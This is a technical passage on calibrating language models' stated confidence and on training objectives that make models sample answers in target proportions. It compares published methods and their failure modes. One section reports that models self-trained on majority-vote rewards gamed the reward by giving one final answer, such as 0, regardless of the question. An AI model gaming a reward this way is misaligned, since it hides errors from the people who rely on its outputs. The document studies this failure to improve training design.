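Even for the same answer, the comparison depends on the context in which researchers measure the token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept the answer and the stated probability fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens both directly after the bare question and in the prompt that had produced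 the answer.

| Average over 20 combinations | After the bare question | In the original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the answer's tokens | 0.149 | 0.732 | – |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The stated confidence ranked answers better than the token probabilities in the first context and worse in the second. Large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the average ECE of the token probabilities, because the probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high in the original prompt. In a typical combination, the ECE gap between stated and token confidence moved by 0.287, almost as much as the average gap of 0.304 after the bare question. Which measure did better changed in eight of the 20 combinations on ECE and in eight on AUROC, counting only changes too large to attribute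 to chance. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction.

Kim and Kang recommend reading token probabilities in the prompt where the model will be used. The same precaution applies to the training proposal. A model trained to match its stated probabilities after one plain question may answer differently when an instruction comes first, so developers should also measure the match under the prompts users will write.

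A second experiment suggests that stated confidence depends only weakly on the answer itself. Kim and Kang inserted answers of their own choosing and let the models write only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer and the correct one almost equal confidence.

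### Written confidence in African languages

Written confidence can also become less well calibrated where a model is less accurate. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions that professionals translated from English into 16 African languages. The models answered about half as many questions correctly in these languages as in English. Written confidence and token probabilities had essentially the same ECE in English, but in the African languages the ECE was 0.561 for written confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities.

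The two measurements used different prompts, and the models chose the same option under both on only 73% of the African-language questions. The extra error in written confidence remained on the questions where the choices matched, so different choices do not fully explain it. Written confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers less well than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.60 in the African languages and 0.71 against 0.82 in English.

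Grimbly then fitted a correction for each model and language that makes the confidence levels more accurate without changing how the answers rank by confidence. The ECE of the token probabilities fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but a model that had to keep its error rate as low as in English could still answer only about 7.5% of the questions. For written confidence, the ECE fell to 0.04 while the AUROC stayed near chance. A developer who corrected a model's stated probabilities this way and then used them as training targets would get targets that are right on average but barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

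Most of this recent evidence comes from small open models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Training the words to fit the samples

Repeated samples often contain information that a model's stated confidence lacks, so several teams have trained models to put that information into words. The proposal instead changes the samples to match the stated confidence.

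In early work, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from a model for each trivia question, then trained the model to predict the share that was correct. It gave its predictions through an extra output instead of written text. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, train the model to write its confidence in words. Their procedure has four steps.

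1. Sample 100 answers to each question and merge those that differ only in form. Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1998 World Exposition, and 80 of the answers are Lisbon.
2. Use questions with known answers to find out how often an answer with that frequency is correct. If answers that appear in 80% of runs are correct 65% of the time, Lisbon gets a confidence of 65%.
3. Convert the number into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". Each covers a fifth of the scale, so 65% becomes "high confidence".
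4. Fine-tune the model on its own answers with these phrases attached.

The trained model can state its confidence in a single run. The table compares it with the original model when a prompt asks for confidence, on a general exam benchmark (MMLU) and on questions about social situations (SocialIQA).

| Model and test | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
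| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |

Discrimination improved in every case and exceeded that of corrected token probabilities. But accuracy fell in every case, by up to eight percentage points, so learning to state confidence also changed the answers.

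The second step is essential because a model can repeat a mistake. If it gives one wrong answer in 95 runs out of 100, training on the raw frequency would teach it to state 95% confidence in an error. The Olmo 3 models, for example, kept repeating popular misconceptions.

#### A negative result and a partial rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried a similar method on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, after publicly registering the plan and success criteria. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers.

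The experiment failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every low-confidence example. Gemma had answered 48% of the questions correctly in all ten runs and 36% correctly in none of them, so the remaining targets were nearly all 95%. The model therefore learned to write 95% whatever the question.

Cacioli then removed the filter, a step that was not in the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, better than the 0.701 from a measure based on token probabilities. A control model trained on the same confidence targets in shuffled order stayed at chance, so the gain did not come from learning the format. The improvement was only partial, because the model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and its answers at those levels were correct 22% and 77% of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18.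 Accuracy was again about 50%.

#### Reasoning models that rarely state doubt

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurate confidence directly. One common reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is a Brier penalty. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why this often works poorly. Before such training, three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their wrong answers also came with high confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces, so low numbers get little chance to prove better.

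Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a type of problem, but states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 runs and 40% in the other. The average penalty is 0.54 for writing 95% and 0.24 for writing 40%, so 40% is the better answer. But the update to each number's logit is its probability times its advantage over the average reward, as in Sinha and colleagues' account of mode collapse. For 40%, that is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. If the model wrote each number half the time, the update would be 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, about 25 times larger.

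Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised training stage first. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target for each response halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own correctness. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the success rate is 0.6, so correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the average across all 50 is still 0.6. They then balance the examples so that every confidence level appears equally often, and train the model's reasoning only on the correct responses. With Qwen3-8B, adding this stage reduced the ECE measured after reinforcement learning from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks, without reducing accuracy.

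All three methods grade the samples against known answers before using them as targets. The training proposal includes no check against known answers. On factual questions, it could also remove useful information, because agreement among samples often separates right answers from wrong ones better than the stated numbers do. If training succeeded perfectly, that agreement would always match the stated number, so users could no longer use it as an independent check.

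### Why 70% confidence does not call for 70% of the answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a well-calibrated model gives A a 70% chance of being correct and B a 30% chance. If the model says A in a share s of its runs, its expected accuracy is

0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

Accuracy rises steadily with s, the share of runs in which the model says A, so the model does best by always saying A, which makes it right 70% of the time. If it follows the proposal and says A in 70% of runs, it is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Accuracy falls further if the remaining 30% is split among more answers. With three equally likely alternatives to A, following the proposal makes the model right 52% of the time.

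The stated number follows a different rule. If the model always answers A and states confidence c, its expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c²

The score is lowest at c = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Stating 100% would raise it to 0.30. So the model should report its uncertainty exactly and still give its best answer every time.

Calibration scores don't show how much accuracy a model loses by sampling its answers. For example, two models might answer many questions for which A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. One always writes "A, 70%", while the other writes "A, 70%" in 70% of runs and "B, 30%" in the rest. Both have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. The second model has a better AUROC, 0.67 against 0.50, because it gives extra wrong answers with low confidence. A developer who looked only at these scores might prefer the second model, although it is right 58% of the time and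 the first is right 70% of the time.

Repeated runs can recover most of the lost accuracy, but they take more computation. The most common answer among 11 samples from the second model would be right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than a single reply of A. Sampling helps when a program can check the answers, as in some mathematics and coding tasks. Two runs of the second model include a correct answer 79% of the time, compared with 70% for two runs of a model that always says A. But a system that can check answers could simply try A and then B.

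### Requests with one right answer and requests for variety

Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example that distinguishes confidence from sampling frequency. A model asked to name a composite number (one with a divisor other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100 can pick a number at random and be right about three times in four. Its success rate reflects how many composite numbers are in that range, not whether the model knows what a composite number is.

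Lin and colleagues' test includes the opposite case, in which a model is asked to name a prime number below 208. There are 46 such primes. A model that names each of them equally often gives every answer a probability of about 2%, yet it is always right and should state a confidence near 100%. Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence for questions with many correct answers because the model divides its probability among them.

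What a stated probability means, and how often the model should give the answer, therefore depend on the request:

| Request | What the probability beside an answer should mean | How often to give each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which city hosted the 1998 World Exposition? | The chance that the answer is correct | Always the most likely one |
| Name a prime number below 208 | The chance that the number is prime | Any mix of correct answers |
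| Suggest a Portuguese city for a weekend | A suitable share of the suggestions | In the listed proportions |
| Answer this survey question as a member of the public | The share of people who would give the answer | In the listed proportions |
| Flip a fair coin | The frequency that the request sets | Half heads, half tails |

The training proposal suits only the last three rows. A list such as "Lisbon 70%, Porto 30%" looks the same whether the model is unsure of a fact or is recommending a mix, so a program that reads only the numbers can't distinguish the two cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a standard distinction between uncertainty that comes from the question, such as when it has several valid answers, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. A developer would have to sort the training prompts by this distinction, or ask for the list in words that allow only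 one reading, such as "In what proportion of 100 separate replies should each city appear?"

The same question can call for different distributions of answers depending on the task. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model should answer Canberra every time. If a researcher asks it to simulate 1,000 members of the public answering the same question in a geography quiz, the share of Sydney replies should match the share of people who make that mistake.

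## Training objectives that match a distribution

When a request calls for a mix of answers, the developer needs a loss (a number that training lowers) that is smallest when the model samples in the right proportions. Let q(x) be the target probability of answer x, and π(x) the probability that the model outputs x. Published methods take q from the prompt, the task or a reward, so training changes only π. A target that the model writes itself is less reliable, because the same training can change it too.

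### Cross-entropy over a list of answers

For a known q, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, used cross-entropy:

L = −Σ q(x) ln π(x)

Ordinary next-token training uses the same formula with one correct continuation per example. Here every valid answer counts, weighted by its target probability. The loss splits into two parts:

L = KL(q‖π) + H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x)

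H(q), the entropy of the target, does not depend on the model, so lowering L lowers the KL divergence, and L is lowest when π equals q. The paper's derivation subtracts the entropy when it should add it, but this does not affect training because the term is constant. For a target of 50/30/20 and a model that samples at 95/4/1, L is 1.91, of which 0.88 is KL divergence and 1.03 is entropy.

If each answer is a single token, a training step changes the score of answer x in proportion to q(x) − π(x). Lisbon's score falls by 0.45 units, while Porto's rises by 0.26 and Faro's by 0.19.

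Zhang and colleagues require that no answer be the beginning of another. The text "10" begins with "1", so without an end marker the model can never give "10" a higher probability than "1". Adding an end-of-text token to each answer meets this requirement. The loss also requires a complete list of answers. This was impractical for baby names, so the researchers used a sample of 200 names from US birth records as the target. A model that fitted this target perfectly would never produce any other name, but in practice most names the trained models produced were not in the sample.

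### From whole answers to next tokens

A model chooses tokens, not whole answers, so the target for an answer has to become a target for each token. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, do this with a prefix tree, which groups answers by how they begin. After the partial answer p, the target probability of the next token v is

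q(v | p) = (total probability of answers that begin with p, then v) / (total probability of answers that begin with p)

Suppose the target is 12 with probability 0.3, 17 with 0.2, 35 with 0.4 and 38 with 0.1, and each digit is one token. The tree gives these targets:

| Text so far | Target for the next digit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1: 0.5, 3: 0.5 |
| 1 | 2: 0.6, 7: 0.4 |
| 3 | 5: 0.8, 8: 0.2 |

Multiplying the token probabilities along a branch recovers the original probability of the answer. For the answer 12, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A uniform distribution over answers may not be uniform over tokens. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, for example, 12 begin with 1, while 11 begin with each digit from 2 to 9.

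At each point in the tree, the loss is the KL divergence from the target for the next token to the model's probabilities:

ℓ(p) = Σ q(v | p) ln (q(v | p) / π(v | p))

Training draws an answer from q and averages ℓ over the steps that lead to it. Baldelli and colleagues call this the soft-target method. Summing ℓ over the steps instead would make the expected loss exactly KL(q‖π) for whole answers. Averaging gives the tokens of long answers less weight but leaves the minimum at the target. The tree also shows which step an error comes from. If a model starts with 1 in 90% of runs but then picks the second digit with the correct probabilities, the entire KL divergence of 0.51 comes from the first digit.

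Their hard-target method needs no tree. It draws an answer from q and trains on that answer as if it were the only correct one. The loss for a single draw is −ln π(x), and its average over draws is

Σ q(x) × (−ln π(x))

which is the cross-entropy again. The difference is noise. A single draw of Faro teaches the model to answer Faro, and only many draws together teach it 20%. Baldelli and colleagues therefore take 16 new draws per prompt in each pass through the data and make about ten times as many updates as with soft targets. In return, the developer needs only a way to draw from q, not a list of everything it contains.

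Both methods train on replies with a fixed form, and Baldelli and colleagues turn off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. Reinforcement learning can leave reasoning on because it samples complete replies and uses only their answers, so it doesn't have to sum over all possible reasoning.

### One score for the whole group

GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for a prompt and gives each a reward. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

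A program can reward each rollout on a math problem for being correct, but a 70/30 split can only be judged over many rollouts, because both answers are allowed and only their frequencies matter. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a reward for one text cannot express a requirement such as "half of all texts should mention a woman".

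If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, based on how closely the group matches the target, the model learns nothing, because each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the target is A 70% and B 30%, and five rollouts give A, A, A, A and B. The group's total variation distance from the target is 0.1, so every rollout gets a reward of −0.1. The average is also −0.1, so every advantage is zero. Arabi and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the shared score is, and in a ten-step trial the measured gradient was zero at every step.

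They also tried to fix this by splitting 256 rollouts into four subgroups of 64 and comparing each subgroup's score with the average of the four. The advantages are then no longer zero, but every rollout in a subgroup gets the same advantage, whether its answer was too common or too rare.

More seriously, the repaired reward can favour mode collapse. It rewards a low average TV over groups of 64 draws, but even a perfect sampler's groups have some TV by chance. Arabi and colleagues give an example with one answer at 90% and 64 rare answers that share the other 10%. A perfect sampler's groups have an average TV of 0.106, while a model that always gives the common answer scores better, with a TV of 0.100.

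### The witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues' solution gives each rollout its own advantage, which depends on how over- or under-represented its answer is. They derive it from maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. MMD looks for the test function whose average differs most between the two distributions. That function is called the witness. When answers either match exactly or not at all, the witness at x is proportional to π(x) − q(x), and the squared distance is

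MMD² = Σ (π(x) − q(x))²

To lower this distance, training should follow its negative gradient, the direction of steepest decrease. Since ∇π(x) = π(x) ∇ln π(x), that direction is

−∇MMD² = Σ π(x) × 2(q(x) − π(x)) × ∇ln π(x)

The factor π(x) makes the sum an average over the model's own samples. Each sample with answer x should therefore get an advantage of 2(q(x) − π(x)). The model's exact probability π(x) is unknown, but the other rollouts in the group provide an estimate. If f(x) is the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer, the witness advantage is

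A = 2(q(x) − f(x))

The other rollouts are independent of the one being scored, so f(x) equals π(x) on average and the expected update is exactly the negative gradient. For the five rollouts A, A, A, A and B:

| | Each A | The B |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share among the other four rollouts | 0.75 | 0 |
| Witness advantage | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| After subtracting the group average of 0.04 | −0.14 | 0.56 |

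Training makes B more likely and A less likely, as it should when A has come up too often. If the count included each rollout's own answer, the final advantages would be −0.08 and 0.32, which would weaken the correction in this group and, on average, bias training towards fewer answers. GAPO, an earlier method that Arabi and colleagues discuss, does include the rollout's own answer, and it assumes that all valid answers should be equally common.

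Subtracting the group average adds a smaller bias in the same direction, because that average depends on the rollout's own answer. With groups of five rollouts, the expected update would settle at about 77/23 instead of 70/30. With 64, it would settle at 70.3/29.7, and the error cannot exceed a total variation distance of 0.016. With two, it would favour A until the model answered only A.

The method also needs varied answers within each group. If all the rollouts in a group give the same answer, their advantages are equal, and subtracting the average leaves zero. A model that answers Lisbon 95% of the time would produce an all-Lisbon group of 64 only about 4% of the time. But GPT-4o's measured probabilities on the 70/30 target implied one B in about 2.5 million calls, so nearly every group would provide no training signal. Cross-entropy does not have this limitation because it uses the model's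 probability of B, even if B is never sampled.

### Rare answers and the size of the correction

A simpler reward would keep only the sign of the witness advantage, giving +1 to answers that are too rare and −1 to answers that are too common. Arabi and colleagues show that this reward works for common answers but fails for rare ones. It is a natural choice for reducing TV, whose gradient depends only on whether each answer's probability is above or below its target.

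Take an answer with a target of 0.001 in a group of 64. Among the other 63 rollouts, its share is either zero or at least 1/63, about 0.016. The sign is therefore +1 whenever no other rollout gave the answer and −1 whenever one did. The average reward is

2(1 − π(x))⁶³ − 1

and the target appears nowhere in it. The reward stays positive until π(x) reaches about 0.011, which is 11 times too high. An answer with a target of 0.01 would get exactly the same treatment.

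The full witness advantage keeps the size of the error. When no other rollout gave the answer, the advantage is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002. When one other rollout did, it is 2 × (0.001 − 0.016), or about −0.03. The frequent small rewards and the occasional larger penalties cancel out when the model gives the answer once in 1,000 runs.

This matters for any list with many unlikely entries, such as first names or all Portuguese towns, but it matters little for a survey question with five options, unless one of the options is very unlikely.

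### Forward and reverse KL

Cross-entropy and both of Baldelli and colleagues' methods lower the forward KL divergence, KL(q‖π), which averages over answers drawn from the target distribution q, while the reverse divergence, KL(π‖q), averages over answers drawn from the model π. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a model that can produce any distribution should learn the same one with either.

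The forward and reverse divergences lead to different results when the model cannot match the target. Suppose the target is Lisbon 59%, Porto 40% and Faro 1%, and a limited model can produce only 98/1/1 or an even split. The forward divergence is 1.18 for 98/1/1 and 0.37 for the even split, so minimising it selects the even split, which covers Porto. The reverse divergence is 0.46 for 98/1/1 and 0.92 for the even split, so minimising it selects 98/1/1, which rarely produces Faro. Researchers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking.

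The directions also differ in how quickly they raise the probability of an answer the model samples too rarely. The table shows how strongly each loss changes the scores of the three cities when the target is 50/30/20 and the model samples at 95/4/1, assuming each city is a single token. Only the proportions within a column matter, since the developer can rescale any column with the learning rate.

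| City | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared distance (witness advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | −0.45 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Porto | +0.26 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Faro | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Forward KL raises Faro's score almost as strongly as Porto's. The other two losses scale each answer's change by how often the model already gives that answer, so Faro recovers slowly under them. If Faro's probability were one in a million, forward KL would still raise its score by about 0.2, while the other two would hardly change it.

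Forward KL can also work with rollouts, as Korbak and colleagues explain. Its gradient corresponds to weighting each sampled answer by q(x) / π(x), which is 0.53 for Lisbon, 7.5 for Porto and 20 for Faro. Subtracting 1 from each weight reduces the noise without changing the average update. But Faro still has a weight of 19 and appears once in 100 runs, so the updates are erratic. The witness advantage always lies between −2 and 2, so training is steadier, but rare answers recover more slowly.

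One practical advantage of reverse KL is that it needs samples only from the model. This is decisive when the target covers all possible solutions to a mathematics problem, because nobody can list them or sample from them, but irrelevant when the target is a written list of three cities, because a program can sample from the list as many times as needed. Preserving the model's other abilities may be a better reason to train on its own samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how forward KL can pull probability away from existing behaviour to cover a new target, while reverse KL can adjust the new behaviour and leave the old one alone.

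### Targets that come from a reward

The usual RLHF objective also matches a distribution. Korbak and colleagues prove that maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*), where the implicit target π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β) is the objective's optimum. The reward r, the penalty strength β and the starting model π₀ determine the target's proportions, so nobody specifies proportions such as 50/30/20 directly.

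Other methods aim for a target made from rewards more openly. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are models that learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward R(x). For text, one of their losses is

(ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x))²

where Z is the sum of all the rewards. If Lisbon, Porto and Faro have rewards of 5, 3 and 2, Z is 10, and the loss is zero for all three cities only when the model samples at 50/30/20. For a long piece of text, nobody can compute Z. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, therefore train a small additional network to estimate it. *GFlowRL* (2026) replaces that network, which is unstable when trained alongside a very large model, with an estimate from the group of rollouts. A written list needs neither, because its probabilities already add up to 1.

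FlowRL's target is π₀(x) exp(β r(x)) / Z. A larger β gives the reward more influence here, the opposite of its effect in the RLHF formula. As at the RLHF optimum, outputs with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the starting model, so a model that matches the target perfectly could still answer "Lisbon" 95 times for every four times it answers "Porto".

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) build a target distribution over each group of rollouts. Each rollout gets a share proportional to exp(r / α), where r is its reward and α controls how strongly the reward affects the shares. The loss is the average squared difference between these shares and the model's relative preferences. They use squared differences because forward KL contains the ratio of target to model probability, q / π, which can become very large. They add this loss to the ordinary GRPO objective,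 so the final model is a compromise between matching the target and earning the most reward.

The paper blames mode collapse on reverse KL, but its derivation suggests that the target distribution is at least as responsible. It treats GRPO as the limit in which α goes to zero. In that limit, the target puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer, so minimizing forward KL would also collapse the model onto that answer.

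Neither method quite trains a model to sample in proportion to the reward when replies differ in length, because both divide the log-probability of a reply by its number of tokens. Zhu and colleagues found this division necessary for stable training on replies of up to 8,000 tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token reply and a ten-token reply have the same average log-probability. Li and colleagues' loss therefore treats them as equally likely, although the model produces the short one about 500 times as often. A developer who wants particular frequencies should leave out the division, and can do so when answers are short.

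Dividing an answer's reward by how common the answer already is can also lead to proportional sampling. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides each rollout's reward by the number of similar rollouts in its group, where similarity is a matter of degree. If only exact matches counted as similar and the rewards were the target probabilities, each of the four As would get 0.7 / 4 = 0.175 and the B would get 0.3. These rewards are proportional to q(x) divided by each answer's observed share, so in this case the method estimates the forward KL weights. Unlike exact matching, the paper's similarity measure could also treat "Lisbon" and "Try the capital" as nearly the same answer.

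All these methods could train towards 50/30/20, but only if the rewards encoded those proportions.

### When the model writes the target

Now let w(x) be the probability that the model writes beside answer x. If w stays fixed, it simply takes the place of q in any of the losses above. The trouble starts when training may change the words as well as the samples. Suppose the only aim is that the two should agree:

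| List and samples both at | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 95/4/1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 100/0/0 | 0 | 0 |

KL divergence is zero whenever the stated and sampled distributions match, so it does not favour an informative list over "Lisbon 100%". Cross-entropy is worse because it favours "Lisbon 100%". It equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, which doesn't affect training when the target is fixed. But when the model writes the target itself, it can lower the loss by writing a less varied list.

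If the loss compares the stated list with a small number of samples, sampling noise also favours a model that always gives the same answer. A model that states 50/30/20 and samples from exactly that distribution still has an average total variation distance (TV) of about 0.17 between its list and ten samples, while a model that states 100% for Lisbon and always answers Lisbon has a TV of zero.

Training on majority votes shows the possible effects of such a shortcut. The model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one, without an answer key. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the favoured answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) adds that when the majority is wrong, the right answer can vanish from the samples early in training,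 and even a perfect checker cannot recover it after that.

The model can also learn to give the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes training runs in which agreement suddenly jumped while accuracy on new problems collapsed, because the models were giving one final answer almost regardless of the prompt. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because every rollout gave the same answer.

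A majority vote directly rewards a model for concentrating probability on fewer answers, whereas a loss that compares its list of stated probabilities with its samples may only permit this. The parallel therefore shows a risk of training for agreement without another check, but it doesn't imply that every version of the proposal would cause concentration.

### Holding the target still

The simplest safeguard is to save a copy of the model before training and take every list from that copy. The copy's weights never change, so the target stays fixed. If the copy writes 50/30/20, a trained model that always answers Lisbon has a large loss, no matter how its own lists have changed.

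The copy may write a slightly different list of probabilities each time. This does no harm with cross-entropy or the witness advantage, because both are linear in the target probabilities. Alternating between 50/30/20 and 45/35/20 therefore has the same average effect as training on 47.5/32.5/20. Reverse KL is not linear in the target, so a developer who uses it should average the lists first.

A weaker safeguard is a stop-gradient, which takes lists from the current model but treats their probabilities as constants when computing each update, so the update cannot lower the loss by changing the list. The same applies in reinforcement learning if only the plain answers receive rewards. But the same weights produce the list and the answers, so training on the answers may still change the next list.

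Small errors could then build up. With 64 rollouts, the witness advantage settles on a distribution about 1.6% further from an even split than its target. If every new list copied the model's latest samples and training ran to completion each time, 50/30/20 would become roughly 70/26/4 after 50 rounds. Real lists may not follow the samples so closely, but a frozen copy removes the risk.

### Comparison with self-distillation

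Taking lists from a frozen copy resembles self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra context c, such as a worked solution, and the student sees only the question x. The student writes a response y, and training lowers

Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎))

which compares the two sets of next-token probabilities at every step t of that response. In Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, a teacher fixed at the initial model worked better than one that changed with the student.

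This method would probably fail if used directly, by showing the teacher the list 50/30/20, asking it for one city and training the student on the teacher's token probabilities. GPT-4o answered at roughly 98/2/1 even when the prompt asked for 50/30/20, and a teacher that did the same would pass the collapse on to the student. The proposal instead has a program read the numbers from the teacher's list and use them as the student's target.

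Kim and colleagues also found that training on responses from a teacher that has the correct answers can lower a student's accuracy. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was given the full solution to a mathematics problem, it used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about nine times per response, compared with about 180 times without the solution. Training the model on 800 of these confident, correct responses taught it to write as if it knew the solution in advance, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 55% to 20%. Training on 800 correct responses written without the solutions lowered the score only to 51%.

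Lists can have a similar mismatch if the prompt that produces them contains information the plain prompt lacks. Suppose a developer collects separate lists for Democrats and Republicans but trains the model on a plain prompt that names neither party. The model can then learn only the average of the two lists. The plain prompt should therefore contain everything the list depends on, but not the list itself.

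### Scoring the words against outcomes

A frozen copy prevents the list from getting worse, but it also preserves every mistake in it. Correcting the list requires outside evidence. If o is the answer that a real person gave, the developer can train the words with the loss −ln w(o). When people's answers follow a distribution t, the average loss is

−Σ t(x) ln w(x)

which is smallest when w equals t. Suppose travellers choose Lisbon, Porto and Faro in the proportions 20/50/30. Writing 50/30/20 costs 1.22 on average, and writing the true proportions costs 1.03. Writing "Lisbon 100%" has an infinite cost, because some travellers go elsewhere. This loss therefore rules out trivial agreement.

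For factual questions, *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the same principle to verbalized confidence. It takes the probability the model assigns to each confidence value it could write, and uses these probabilities to compute a Brier score against whether the answer was correct.

A developer could combine the two kinds of training in one loss:

L = −ln w(o) − Σ stopgrad(w(x)) ln π(x)

The first term trains the model's stated probabilities on outcomes, and the second trains its samples to match those probabilities. Because of the stop-gradient, the second term gives the model no direct incentive to change its stated probabilities to fit its samples.

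A model can also be trained to state probabilities that match its samples. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the target for stated confidence as the share of the model's samples that agree with its most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Such training may still help, since Cacioli points to evidence that models have usable information about their own correctness that their written confidence doesn't convey. But training the stated probabilities and the samples to match each other at the same time, without using outcomes, would bring back the problem of trivial agreement.

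Outcomes are not always available. Surveys record people's answers, but no data set contains the right mix of weekend suggestions. Where many real answers exist, the model's sampling can be trained on them directly. The written list of probabilities is therefore most useful for questions without survey data, if scoring it on known questions also makes it more accurate on new ones.

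## Training experiments and what they changed

Training a model to match a known target distribution makes its samples much more accurate. Part of the improvement carries over to distributions and tasks outside the training data, but the training sometimes weakens other abilities. The targets in these experiments came from formulas, data or the researchers' own choices, so the experiments test whether a model can learn to sample in given proportions. They don't test whether the probabilities a model states are worth following.

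### Learning to sample

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy to train three chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to pick a random number from 1 to 10. Before this training, Llama-2-13B-chat chose 5 more than 60% of the time and produced only seven of the ten numbers in 1,000 tries. Training raised the normalized entropy of its answers from 0.46 to 0.99, where 1 is an even split. When the researchers trained it on random first names instead, the number of different names in 1,000 tries rose from 129 to 490, compared with 714 in a sample of the same size from US birth records.

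Baldelli and colleagues tested a much wider range of models and distributions. They trained 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to draw numbers from 24 families of mathematical distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. Some of the new families, such as a bell curve cut off at both ends, were closely related to the training families. Others were quite different, including one with four peaks at locations given in the prompt. No training family had more than one peak inside its range.

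The error for each test prompt was the Wasserstein distance between 1,000 sampled numbers and the target distribution, scaled by the target's width. Training cut this error by a median factor of two to four. With an equal number of updates, the soft-target and hard-target methods did equally well. The improvement also held across four rewordings of the prompt, and even the worst wording after training gave better samples than the best wording before it.

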